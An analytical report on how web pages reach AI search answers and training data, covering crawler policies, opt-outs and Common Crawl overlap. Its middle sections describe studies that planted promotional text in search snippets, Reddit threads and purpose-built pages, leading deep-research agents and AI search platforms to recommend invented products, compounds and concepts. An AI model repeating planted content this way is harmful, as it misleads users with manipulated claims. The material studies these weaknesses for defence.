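A page's place in the answers can also be temporary. Chen and Koudas split the 90 days into two-week windows and measured how much of the pattern of citations within a website carried over between them. For ChatGPT, neighbouring windows shared 40% of the variation, but windows ten weeks apart shared only 14%. A page that search finds today could therefore drop out of the answers within a few months, even if nobody removes it.

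What the model learned in training also influences these searches. ChatGPT put familiar brands into its queries and preferred familiar websites. In 46% of the cases where it named a brand, no retrieved page supported the mention. The test used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, and larger ones may behave differently. A model that learned a false claim in training might write searches that are more likely to return pages repeating it. The study didn't test this, but it would make the two routes less separate.

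### A few pages behind many questions

*Deep-research agents* run dozens of searches and write a long report with sources. In a paper released in May 2026 and later revised, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that running many searches protects these agents from any single bad page less than one might expect.

Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, received 176 questions. The questions fell into 11 groups, each containing different wordings of questions on one topic, such as cancelling a Comcast contract or choosing antivirus software. Pages from large sites with user-generated content made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved, and more than half of those were on Reddit. Depending on the agent, 54, 163 or 40 user-editable pages came up for at least two questions in the same group, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube page for 11 different questions.

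The researchers chose topics where forum advice is common and manipulation could be profitable, so these figures don't apply to questions in general. For weight-loss supplements, no agent had more than one recurring page of this kind.

Next they simulated an attack. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-editable page that had come up most often and wrote about 13 words promoting an invented product or business. Whenever the search returned that page, their software added the words to its *snippet*, the short extract a search engine shows with each result, without changing the live page. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit result praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, and Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as highly recommended.

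The invented name never appeared in a report unless the altered snippet had come back, so the overall success rate is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{mention}) = \Pr(\text{returned}) \times \Pr(\text{mention} \mid \text{returned})$$

| Agent | Altered snippet returned | Name mentioned, if returned | Name mentioned, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
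| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the middle rates, 38–51%, as a share of all reports, but they apply only to runs that returned the altered snippet. Across all runs, the rates were 22–37%.

Even these lower rates probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The researchers picked their target pages from the agents' own search records, which a real attacker would have to approximate. All three agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The topic made a large difference too. When a search returned the altered snippet, STorM always mentioned the name of an invented roadside-assistance service but never that of an invented cryptocurrency investment.

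After the first version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported that people were already trying this on them. The researchers then ran Co-STORM on 460 varied supplement questions. Its searches returned the altered snippet for 99 of them, and 46 reports (10%) recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

The researchers did not attack commercial products, because that would have required publishing false text on the real web, so they could only count the sources those products cited. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so a planted comment could affect Gemini's answers much more than OpenAI's.

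### Snippet or full page

The simulated attack skipped the step in which a search engine chooses which words of a page to quote. A real snippet holds about 25 words, and someone who adds a comment to a long thread can't make the engine quote it. If the engine quotes something else, an agent that reads only snippets never sees the planted text. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov didn't measure how often an engine would pick the planted words, so the rates in the table are also conditional on the engine picking them.

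The attacker avoids this problem when agents read the whole page, but the planted text then has to compete with everything else there. In a second experiment, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of complete Reddit threads, altering up to three threads per topic. When a search returned an altered thread, the agents mentioned the invented name in 30–53% of reports, compared with 42–62% in the earlier test with three altered snippets. Each agent's rate fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, a modest drop given that the planted words made up at most 4% of the text.

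When a user asks a question, an AI company's own software often fetches the full page, but it can fail to read parts of it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers put secret codes on web pages and asked AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to report them. No model could have guessed or remembered the codes, so a correct reply showed that the service had read that part of the page.

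None of the services read text that appears only after a page's scripts have run, and Common Crawl misses this text too. xAI's service read only the first 0.5 megabytes of a page, which is enough for most pages but cuts off the end of very long ones. Reddit blocks simple automated requests, so the three open-source agents normally get only snippets from it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also store fetched pages temporarily and reuse them to answer other people's questions. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to a day or more. A correction to the bridge page could take another day to reach some users, even when the software reads the page directly. A failed fetch can also keep a page that was briefly offline out of answers after it returns.

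### From publication to citation

Liu and colleagues tested the whole route on the real web. They invented ten harmless topics, including a late-night soy milk stall, a theme park and a photography project. For each topic, they published one post each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers. The posts contained *markers*, distinctive names or figures that would show where an answer got its information. Every day for seven days, the researchers asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each topic, collecting 2,100 responses in total.

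Of these, 680 (32.4%) cited one of the planted posts and 604 (28.8%) repeated a marker. The first citation came on day 1 for four topics and on day 2 for five. The tenth topic, an aroma storage box, failed completely. The platforms apparently misread or changed its name, so their searches missed the posts.

The share of responses citing a post ranged from zero for the storage box to 58.1% for the photography project. DeepSeek never cited a post on any of the ten topics. Six of the ten platforms were Chinese (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen) and four mainly served the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok). Two of the three publishing sites were also Chinese, and the researchers had chosen all three because they had worked best in an earlier test. The 32.4% average is therefore not a good estimate for an English-speaking user of ChatGPT or Google. It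 is also less precise than 2,100 responses would suggest, because the platforms answered the same 30 questions every day.

That earlier test used nine publishing sites and three topics and produced weaker results. Over the first week, 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a marker. Eight of the ten platforms cited an invented engineering concept, the most for any topic. Three platforms cited an article on whether AI will replace junior programmers, a subject with plenty of existing coverage, and three also cited an article about an invented keyboard.

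Southern (2026) notes in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a trade-press report on the study, that all four English-web tools cited the invented concept but mostly did not cite the articles on other topics. Of the four, only Perplexity cited the article on programmers, and none cited the one on the keyboard.

A system can also cite a page without repeating its claim. After each system had started citing the invented concept, Perplexity linked to a planted article in 37.1% of its responses but never repeated a marker, while Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, linked to one in 85.7% and repeated a marker in 65.7%. Checking only whether a planted page appears among the links will overestimate its influence on some platforms.

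To see whether companies already sell this, Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research method. The service published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its invented terms. This was one purchase on one platform, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

Removal took effect more slowly. The researchers deleted all 27 articles from their earlier test after day 11. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the invented concept on days 12 to 15, when the measurements ended.

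### Data voids

A *data void* is a search term or question for which little or no content exists. Golebiewski and boyd first described how people exploit these gaps in ordinary search engines, for example by coining a phrase, publishing pages about it, and urging others to look it up. Guerra and colleagues published 56 pages, each of which filled one void. Some pages introduced a made-up term, revived an obsolete one, or renamed a familiar idea. Others attached a false claim to a recent event (one claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red) or supported an invented conspiracy.

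The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, and collected 504 responses. Planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the responses, or 42.3% excluding the 15 pages that nobody had submitted to Google. It appeared most often for claims tied to recent events and least often for conspiracy questions.

A skeptical tone barely lowered the success rate, which was 28% for skeptical questions, 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones. The differences weren't statistically significant. Skeptical users got more warnings, but overall only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited a planted page expressed any doubt about it. About 22% of all 504 responses therefore passed on planted content without a warning.

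Answers to these questions are easy to influence because a search engine ranks pages relative to each other. If only one page contains a term, it can rank first even on a site with little standing. The model then reads nothing that contradicts the page, and probably has nothing in memory that does. On a well-covered subject, a planted page has to outrank established ones, and if it does, the model will probably also read pages that contradict it.

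The results for the invented keyboard suggest that the wording of the question matters too. Nobody had written about that keyboard before, but some questions asked for buying advice, so it had to compete with real products. Guerra and colleagues always used the void's own terms or premise in their questions, assuming that someone had already planted the idea in the user's mind, so their success rates don't apply to a person who asks broadly about a subject and has never heard the term.

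The small town's bridge from the earlier example is close to a natural data void. Perhaps two or three pages mention it, and a question about it has to include the town's name, which leads a search engine straight to those pages. A page with the wrong year, whether planted or an honest mistake, would have few competitors.

The experiments on invented topics show only that a page can reach an answer through retrieval. Liu and colleagues checked before publishing that none of the ten platforms could give specific information about their invented concepts and products, so every marker that later appeared must have come from search rather than a model's memory. The experiments therefore can't measure how often a model's memory and its search results share a source. Measuring that requires claims old enough, and common enough on the web, to have reached the training data as well.

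## Crawlers and data licences that serve both training and search

A page reaches both a model's training data and a search index most directly when one company fetches it once and uses the copy for both. OpenAI's two main crawlers are GPTBot, which collects pages for training, and OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for search in ChatGPT. A site can admit one and refuse the other in *robots.txt*, a small file that tells crawlers which parts of the site they may fetch. If a site admits both, OpenAI says it "may use the results from just one crawl for both use cases".

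OpenAI's stated reason for reusing a crawl is to avoid fetching pages twice, but it doesn't say how often it does this. The sentence about reuse is missing from Search Engine World's *OpenAI*, a repost of OpenAI's page from March 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* shows the later edit that added it. OpenAI may have changed its practice then, or only its description. Akamai, which carries web traffic for many large sites, noticed that GPTBot's activity was slightly offset from OAI-SearchBot's and suspected a connection, but called this unproven.

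The site with the bridge page probably has no rules for either bot, so it admits both. OpenAI could fetch the page once, put one copy in its search index and send another to the pipeline that filters training text. The two copies would be identical, including any false edit that was online at the time.

### Who crawls for what

The table covers eight companies. The names of Anthropic's crawlers come from Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, whose reporter checked Anthropic's help page on October 30, 2026. The rows for Meta, Amazon and Perplexity are based on those companies' own 2025 descriptions, which may have changed.

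| Company | Crawler for search | Crawler for training | Can one fetch serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | GPTBot | Yes, if the site admits both |
| Google | Googlebot | Googlebot and other Google crawlers | Yes, with an opt-out (Google-Extended) |
| Microsoft | Bingbot | Bingbot | Yes, with an opt-out (page tags) |
| Apple | Applebot | Applebot | Yes, with an opt-out (Applebot-Extended) |
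| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | ClaudeBot | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Meta | Meta-WebIndexer, Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-ExternalAgent | Yes |
| Amazon | Amzn-SearchBot | Amazonbot | Not with Amzn-SearchBot, according to Amazon |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | None for foundation models | No, according to Perplexity |

So at least five of the eight can supply both uses from a single fetch. Separate crawlers can still collect the same page. ClaudeBot and Claude-SearchBot can each fetch the bridge page on different days, and Anthropic's model and its search results would then share a source. Perplexity also offers models from other developers, whose crawlers may have collected the page long before PerplexityBot did. Microsoft sells search results to other AI companies, and PPC Land quotes its claim that "Microsoft grounding powers nearly every major AI assistant in the market". (*Grounding*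 means giving a model retrieved text to base its answer on.) Microsoft is describing its own product, but a chatbot can clearly combine one company's training crawl with another company's index.

Some companies also run fetchers that retrieve pages only when a user asks for something, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it, so a page can still appear in an answer even if its publisher disallows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI doesn't list training among the uses of ChatGPT-User.

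### Controls on use instead of fetching

Google-Extended is a name that site owners can put in robots.txt to tell Google what it may do with pages that Googlebot and Google's other crawlers fetch anyway. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) points out that no server log will ever record a visit from it, because no crawler has that name. Google's *Changelog* describes the crawling infrastructure as shared across products including Search, Shopping, News, AdSense and Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

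As of September 2026, Google-Extended covered both the use of a page to train future Gemini models and its use to ground answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's crawler documentation describes no way for a site to keep a page out of Gemini's training while leaving it available to ground answers in the Gemini app.

OpenAI lets a publisher put its pages in search but keep them out of training. The setting for the Gemini app bundles the two uses, so a publisher has to allow both or neither. Every page the app may use for grounding is therefore also one whose owner hasn't objected to Gemini training on it. The page might still fail the training filters or be too new, but the setting doesn't create any search-only pages for that app.

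Blocking Google-Extended doesn't remove a page from Google Search's AI Overviews, which appear at the top of the results, or from AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. In August 2026, Google rolled out a separate opt-out for those features worldwide in Search Console, its tool for site owners. Google published new explanations of all these controls in November and said it had not changed how it honours Google-Extended, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control*.

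Apple's arrangement resembles Google's. Applebot crawls for Siri and Apple's other search features, and a site can block Applebot-Extended to keep the same pages out of training. According to No Hacks, Applebot-Extended makes no requests of its own, like Google-Extended.

In 2023, Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* applied two existing page tags, NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE, to both its chatbot's answers and the training of its models. A page with neither tag was available for both uses. From February 1, 2027, Microsoft will honour separate preferences for training and grounding, and after March 1 it will stop treating the old tags as AI opt-outs. A site will then be able to let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, use its pages in answers without allowing training on them.

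On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single robots.txt instruction against AI training, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic drafted. A site names `__usage_ai-training` where it would normally name a crawler, then lists the paths it wants to withhold. Only Microsoft has given an exact start date, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Google aims for early 2027, OpenAI for "the coming months", and Anthropic has started work without naming a date. The draft defines AI training as using content to change a generative model's learned parameters, so it doesn't cover models that only rank or classify pages.

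The defaults probably matter more than the instruction. Under the draft, a site that doesn't use the new name counts as having expressed no preference, even if its robots.txt contains a general rule against all crawlers. The town's history site will almost certainly stay in that group.

All these controls depend on the company that holds the copy. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports Google's explanation that the robots.txt standard covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards. A report from the RFC Editor, which publishes internet standards, describes a "crawl time vs. inference time" problem. A site states its wishes when the crawler arrives, but the operator may use the copy later, for several purposes, in systems no longer connected to the crawler.

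### What courts and regulators have learned about Google

In Google's US antitrust case, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified in May 2025 that Google's search division could train its AI on pages whose publishers had opted out of AI training, provided the result was for use in search. Bloomberg reported that, according to a document shown in court, the opt-outs removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one dataset. That figure can't be generalised to the web as a whole. The testimony also predates the Search Console control.

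The court in Google's search monopoly case didn't change this arrangement much. On September 2, 2025, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but banned exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Publishers did not get the AI opt-out that the plaintiffs had requested, and most were "sorely disappointed", according to AdExchanger's *Judge Mehta's Remedies For Google's Search Monopoly Won't Cure What Ails Publishers*. The court filed its final judgment in December 2025.

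On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a binding rule that requires Google to give publishers effective control over how generative AI uses their search content (*Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). The CMA's formal notice requires these controls to "cover the training and grounding" of Google's AI services, for anything shown to people in the UK. The rule is strong evidence that content gathered for search can serve both purposes. It is weaker evidence about volume, since it doesn't specify how many pages Google uses for both.

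Google also told the CMA that it couldn't feasibly remove content already added to its search AI models, and the CMA's decision doesn't require it to. An opt-out therefore separates training from search only for later training. If the bridge page was in the data for an existing model, a new line in robots.txt won't remove the 1911 date from that model.

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI, but opening an investigation does not establish how Google used them.

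### Licences that cover both uses

Reddit sells AI companies direct access to its posts, under licences that can replace a crawler for both training and search. When Google announced its agreement in February 2024, it said it would get structured access to fresh Reddit content for uses that included display and training. One feed can therefore supply both Google search results and Gemini training runs. OpenAI's agreement, announced in May 2024, brings current Reddit posts into ChatGPT. The uses described in the announcement were understanding and showing Reddit content. Training was not explicitly mentioned, although journalists generally understood the deal to include it.

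Since mid-2024, Reddit has disallowed crawlers in general in its robots.txt. Common Crawl follows robots.txt, so recent Reddit comments should be rare in its snapshots and in the public corpora that developers build from them. A planted Reddit comment could therefore reach a company with a licence through both training and search, but reach a developer who trains on FineWeb only through search. The HALFLIFE estimate of how many planted comments survive used Common Crawl pages, so it is of little use for Reddit. Two of the obstacles in that estimate, text extraction from web pages and the need for a return visit by a crawler, don't apply to a licensed feed. Google and OpenAI presumably still filter what they receive, but neither has published a survival rate.

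Deals like these make robots.txt a poor guide to what data a company has. A count of sites that block GPTBot will include Reddit, even though OpenAI pays for access to Reddit's content.

### Search tools built on training crawls

Researchers sometimes build a search engine directly from a crawl or training corpus. *DeepResearchGym* (Coelho et al., 2025), a free test environment for the deep-research agents described earlier, searches two fixed collections: ClueWeb22-B, the most popular part of ClueWeb22, and one snapshot of FineWeb. It uses fixed collections because commercial search engines change from day to day, so another team can't repeat an experiment on them exactly.

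FineWeb was built to train language models. If an agent searches DeepResearchGym's FineWeb index and its underlying model was trained on the same snapshot, every document the agent retrieves was also available in training. Agreement between the model and a retrieved document is then weak evidence that a claim has independent support. This doesn't invalidate comparisons between agents, which are DeepResearchGym's purpose, but a test of whether a model can catch false retrieved pages would put the model at an unusual disadvantage, because it may have learned the same false claims.

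In the paper's experiments, agents using this index performed about as well as agents using commercial search services. This is encouraging for cheap, repeatable research, and it suggests that a frozen crawl holds much of what these agents need for their test questions. But agents can write reports of similar quality from different pages, so measuring how much of a commercial index Common Crawl contains requires a page-by-page comparison.

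### Sites that refuse training but want search

Many publishers now try to keep the two routes apart. In December 2025, BuzzStream, a company that sells public-relations software, checked 100 leading British and American news sites. Rijo's explainer on Google-Extended gives the results:

| What the site refuses | Share of the 100 news sites |
|---|---|
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 75% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI's training crawler) | 62% |
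| Google-Extended | 46% |

American sites blocked Google-Extended twice as often as British ones (58% against 29%). Publishers have a reason not to block it, since doing so also removes them from Gemini's cited sources. Another reason is the risk of losing visitors. Zhao and Berman found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks.

These sites usually still appear in AI answers after refusing training. BuzzStream found that 92.3% of top news sites that blocked Google-Extended still appeared among the citations of ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. This shows that retrieval often continues, but one citation was presumably enough to count, so blocking may still have reduced how often the sites appeared.

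Leading news sites block AI crawlers much more often than the rest of the web. In 2024, Originality.ai found that 35.7% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked GPTBot and 13.6% blocked Google-Extended. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, reports a count of 509 sites in which 50.9% blocked no AI crawler.

For small sites, the hosting or security provider often makes this choice. On more than 3.8 million domains, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, has added default instructions that permit search and refuse AI training, according to Windows Central's *Cloudflare updates "robots.txt*. By comparison, the August 2026 Common Crawl snapshot covers 33.1 million domains, which may not include all of Cloudflare's. The instructions neither grant nor refuse permission to use pages directly in AI answers.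 If AI companies followed them, search engines could return a large group of pages that models couldn't have learned from.

It is not always clear whether crawler operators follow sites' preferences, particularly with what Cloudflare calls mixed-use crawlers, "bots that blend search, agent use, and training behind a single user agent". Blocking such a bot also removes the site from the operator's search results. Cloudflare's *Say it once* sets conditions for letting mixed-use crawlers through when a site has refused training. For example, the operator has to respect a no-training preference in robots.txt. Google, Apple and Microsoft can keep indexing these sites for search, according to the Polish trade report *Google poprze wspólny znacznik robots.txt do blokowania trenowania AI* (2026). Under this arrangement, the bot still collects the page, and the operator separates search from training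 internally, where neither Cloudflare nor the site owner can observe it.

A site's refusal also doesn't affect existing copies. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that the new shared instruction does nothing about content companies have already collected. A news site that began refusing GPTBot in 2025 may have ten years of articles in older crawl snapshots, and developers can keep training new models on those. Refusals therefore separate training from search most effectively for recent pages.

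### Dates

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its developer added no new text to the training data. Pages published after that date can reach the model's users only through search, although the model may have learned the same claims from older pages. OpenAI gives September 30, 2024 as the cutoff for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, so this applies even to pages published in the ten months before its release.

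A page from before the cutoff may be missing from the training data, because the official cutoff describes the newest text, not the typical text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) checked which versions of changing documents, such as Wikipedia articles, a model predicted best. These versions were often considerably older than the official cutoff. One reason is that new Common Crawl snapshots contain a lot of old text. Another is that deduplication misses many slightly different versions of the same document, so older versions stay in. If the town's historian corrected the bridge page a month before a model's cutoff, the model could easily have seen more copies with 1911 than with the right year.

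Pages also disappear. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center tried in October 2023 to open nearly a million pages that Common Crawl had captured between 2013 and 2023, and found that a quarter were gone, including 38% of those from 2013 and 8% of those from 2023. A search engine that visits a missing page will eventually drop it, but the archived copy remains available for training. If a corpus draws evenly on all those years, about a quarter of its original addresses could be missing from a live index. The share of lost texts is likely lower, because the filters might favour pages that last longer and some of the lost pages have probably moved to new addresses.

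If the history site closes and no other site has copied the page, a model can still answer 1911, but search finds nothing to support it. The person asking then sees a claim without a source instead of a false agreement between the model and search.

With a gap like GPT-5's, a newly planted page would have to stay online and uncorrected for at least ten months, plus the wait for the next data collection, before a model could repeat the claim from both memory and search results.

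### Planted pages may be shared more often

Ordinary publishers increasingly allow some crawlers and block others. Someone who publishes a page to influence AI systems has no reason to block any, and a site with no robots.txt rules allows them all by default. Planted pages that a search engine returns might therefore be more likely than ordinary search results to be in the training data too.

This is an inference, since no published study appears to have taken planted pages from a search index and checked how many were in a training corpus. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) does measure the first step, by comparing the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. It found that 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites disallowed 15.5 AI crawlers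 on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one.

To see what such a difference could do, let $a$ be the share of indexed pages whose sites admit a training crawler, and $q$ the share of those admitted pages that end up in the corpus. The planted pages' advantage is then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{in corpus} \mid \text{planted, indexed})}{\Pr(\text{in corpus} \mid \text{ordinary, indexed})} = \frac{a_{\text{planted}}}{a_{\text{ordinary}}} \times \frac{q_{\text{planted}}}{q_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

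If planted pages were as open to AI crawlers as the misinformation sites, and ordinary pages as open as the reputable ones, the first ratio would be about 0.909/0.400, or 2.3. This exaggerates the difference because it counts a site that refuses any AI crawler as refusing the training crawler in question. If everything after admission were equal, planted pages would be shared 2.3 times as often. They would lose that advantage if an admitted planted page had less than 44% of an admitted ordinary page's chance of entering the corpus.

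The second ratio could well be that low. Common Crawl gives new, poorly linked sites small quotas, and a planted page has often been online for less time than the pages it competes with. Quality filters probably won't offset this, since they depend very little on whether a text is true. But a patient attacker with an old domain could do about as well as an honest publisher at every later step, and would keep most of the 2.3.

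A planted page on its own site may have an advantage over leading newspapers, which search engines favour but which often refuse training. It probably has no advantage over the honest page of a small town's history society, because neither site blocks any crawlers. A comment planted on another person's site takes on that site's crawler policy as well as its reputation. On a newspaper site that refuses GPTBot, the comment can reach ChatGPT's search but can't reach OpenAI's training data through that crawler, while on a forum that admits all crawlers or licenses its posts for both uses, it can reach both.

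## How many indexed pages and sites are also in Common Crawl

In July 2022, a single Common Crawl snapshot contained about 14% of the most popular pages in a commercial search engine's index, and at least one page from about 75% of the sites hosting those pages. Both figures come from the ClueWeb22 collection of Overwijk and colleagues, which seems to provide the only large page-by-page comparison of a search index with Common Crawl. OpenAI and Google don't publish lists of the pages in their training crawls, so Common Crawl serves as a proxy here.

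### What to count and what to divide by

The overlap between two collections can be given as a share of either one or of both combined, and each gives a different figure. Bharat and Broder, in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap*, sampled pages from one search engine and checked whether others had them. In November 1997, AltaVista had 50% of the pages sampled from HotBot, while HotBot had 39% of the pages sampled from AltaVista. The second figure is lower because AltaVista's index was larger, so the shared pages made up a smaller part of it. Of all the pages held by at least one of four engines, fewer than 1.4% were in all four.

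Four measures are useful for comparing search with training data:

| Measure | Counts | Divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Indexed pages | Pages in both the index and the crawl | All pages in the index |
| Returned or cited pages | Appearances in results or answers of pages that are also in the crawl | All such appearances |
| Sites | Sites with at least one page in each collection | All sites in the index |
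| Pages left after filtering | Indexed pages that are also in a training corpus | All pages in the index |

A chatbot user would want to know how often a page that search shows her is also in the text the model trained on, but nobody appears to have published that figure. ClueWeb22 covers indexed pages and sites.

### The ClueWeb22 comparison

Overwijk and colleagues drew their 10 billion pages from the index of a search engine that they don't name. It was presumably Bing, since three of the five authors worked at Microsoft. They built three samples using the engine's predictions of which pages would satisfy searchers. The smallest holds 200 million of the most popular pages. The next adds 1.8 billion pages that searchers visit regularly, and the largest adds 8 billion less-visited pages. They then compared all three with Common Crawl's snapshots from July and August 2022.

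| Sample | Pages also in July | Pages also in August | Sites also in July | Sites also in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million most popular pages (15.0 million sites) | 28.5 million (14%) | 21.0 million (10.5%) | 11.2 million (75%) | 11.4 million (76%) |
| 2 billion pages (45.3 million sites) | 145.4 million (7%) | 102.7 million (5%) | 24.0 million (53%) | 24.6 million (54%) |
| 10 billion pages (66.0 million sites) | 454.9 million (4.5%) | 313.0 million (3%) | 29.1 million (44%) | 30.0 million (45%) |

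Each sample contains the smaller ones, so the most popular pages raise the larger samples' shares. Subtracting the smaller samples gives July shares of 6.5% for the 1.8 billion regularly visited pages and 3.9% for the 8 billion tail pages. A page from the most popular group was nearly four times as likely to be in the snapshot as a page from the tail. The bridge page would probably be in the tail or below it. ClueWeb22 leaves out the barely visited "super tail", so the share for a whole index would probably be lower.

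The 454.9 million shared pages were 12.6% of the 3.6 billion addresses in Common Crawl's July snapshot. The engine had indexed at least that share of the snapshot, because ClueWeb22 is a sample of the engine's larger index.

The page figures in the table are probably a bit too low for 2022. The engine's pages date from around February of that year, and some will have moved or disappeared by the summer. A page can also count as missing if the two collections stored it under slightly different addresses, or if Common Crawl has its text only on another site. Repeating the comparison today could still give a lower share per snapshot, because the July 2022 snapshot held 3.1 billion successfully fetched pages, about 45% more than the August 2026 one, and many publishers now refuse Common Crawl's crawler.

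### Why popular pages overlap more

Common Crawl and the search engine both favour well-linked pages. Common Crawl ranks by links directly, and the engine's prediction model used the link graph as one of its signals. Overwijk and colleagues counted links between pages in their collection, leaving out those in headers and footers. Their totals work out at about 2.7 links from other sites for each of the 200 million most popular pages, but only about 0.15 per page across the full 10 billion, so at least 85% of the full set had no such links.

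One reason the snapshot missed 86% of the most popular pages is that Common Crawl limits how many addresses it accepts from each site. Since the summer of 2021, the limits have been 150,000 addresses per host and 25 million per domain in each snapshot. A popular site with 10 million pages on one host can therefore have at most 1.5% of them in a given snapshot. The twenty largest domains supplied 12.6% of the most popular ClueWeb22 pages but around 2.5% of each Common Crawl snapshot.

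Popular sites also turn crawlers away. Google, Twitter and Pinterest were among the largest domains in the two snapshots by number of addresses, but their share dropped noticeably when Overwijk and colleagues counted only successful fetches. Many sites limit how often a crawler may visit, and they have more reason to relax those limits for a search engine that sends them visitors.

Links are also an imperfect guide to what people read. Overwijk and colleagues cite an estimate from a Common Crawl contributor that the crawl's ranking of domains overlaps by around 33% with a ranking by web traffic.

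### Why sites overlap far more than pages

A site counts as shared if both collections have at least one page from it, even if the pages differ. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages, and a search index and a crawl each take 100 of them at random. On average, 10 of the 100 indexed pages will also be in the crawl, which is a page overlap of 10%, while the site overlap is 100%.

The ClueWeb22 figures fit this pattern. If the sites that both collections covered were at least as large as the average site, they held at least 44% of the 10 billion pages, or 4.4 billion. The July snapshot included 454.9 million of those pages, or at most about one in ten.

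From July to August, the number of indexed pages also in Common Crawl fell by about 30%, while the number of shared sites rose slightly. Common Crawl had returned to much the same sites but fetched different pages.

The presence of a large forum in Common Crawl is very weak evidence that a particular thread is there too. It is stronger evidence for a page on the town's history site, which might have only twenty pages, because a crawler can take all of a site that small. Large sites dominate the page-level averages, so those averages probably understate the chances that a small site's pages are included. But the site may not be in the crawl at all, since more than half of the sites in the full sample weren't in the July snapshot.

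### Adding up many snapshots

Common Crawl has published more than 90 snapshots since 2013, according to Paris and colleagues. A developer can combine many of them, so the share of indexed pages found in one snapshot understates how many the developer could have trained on. The more pages the snapshots have in common, the smaller this gap is.

If each snapshot holds a share $p$ of the indexed pages and the draws are independent, $n$ snapshots together hold

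$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If every snapshot holds the same pages, the total stays at $p$. Averaging July and August gives about 12% for the most popular sample, 6% for the middle one and 4% for the largest.

| Sample | One snapshot | 20 snapshots, same pages | 20 snapshots, independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million most popular | 12% | 12% | 92% |
| 2 billion | 6% | 6% | 71% |
| 10 billion | 4% | 4% | 56% |

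With the same starting figure, then, Common Crawl could hold an eighth of the popular pages or nearly all of them.

Common Crawl's July and August 2022 snapshots had only 104.3 million successfully fetched pages in common, or 3.4% of July's pages, but they shared 31.5 million sites, or 85% of July's. Of the 10 billion pages in ClueWeb22, the July snapshot included 444.3 million successfully fetched pages and the August snapshot 296.2 million. At most 104.3 million of these can be the same, so the two snapshots together held between 6.4% and 7.4% of ClueWeb22, and at least 65% of August's matches were not in July's snapshot.

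This reasoning doesn't help with the 200 million most popular pages. The August crawl had successfully fetched only 19.9 million of those, and all of them could be among the 104.3 million repeats, so the combined share could be from 14% to 24%.

Common Crawl publishes overlap statistics for pairs of snapshots, measured by *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For July and August 2022, the figures above give a Jaccard similarity of about 2% for pages and 71% for sites. Common Crawl also compares content digests, which are fingerprints of what it fetched, and says those overlaps are about as small as the 1% error in its estimates of crawl size. Two snapshots therefore share very few identical copies. But even a changed date or visitor counter gives a page a new fingerprint, so many of the "new" copies probably have nearly the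 same content as the old ones.

Common Crawl's snapshots also aren't independent draws. Its page scores rise with the time since the last fetch, so it tends not to refetch a page soon after fetching it, and neighbouring snapshots overlap less than they would by chance. Over longer periods, other factors increase overlap. The crawler fetches a few well-linked pages repeatedly, while it never fetches others because their site blocks it, their site has used up its quota, or no link leads to them.

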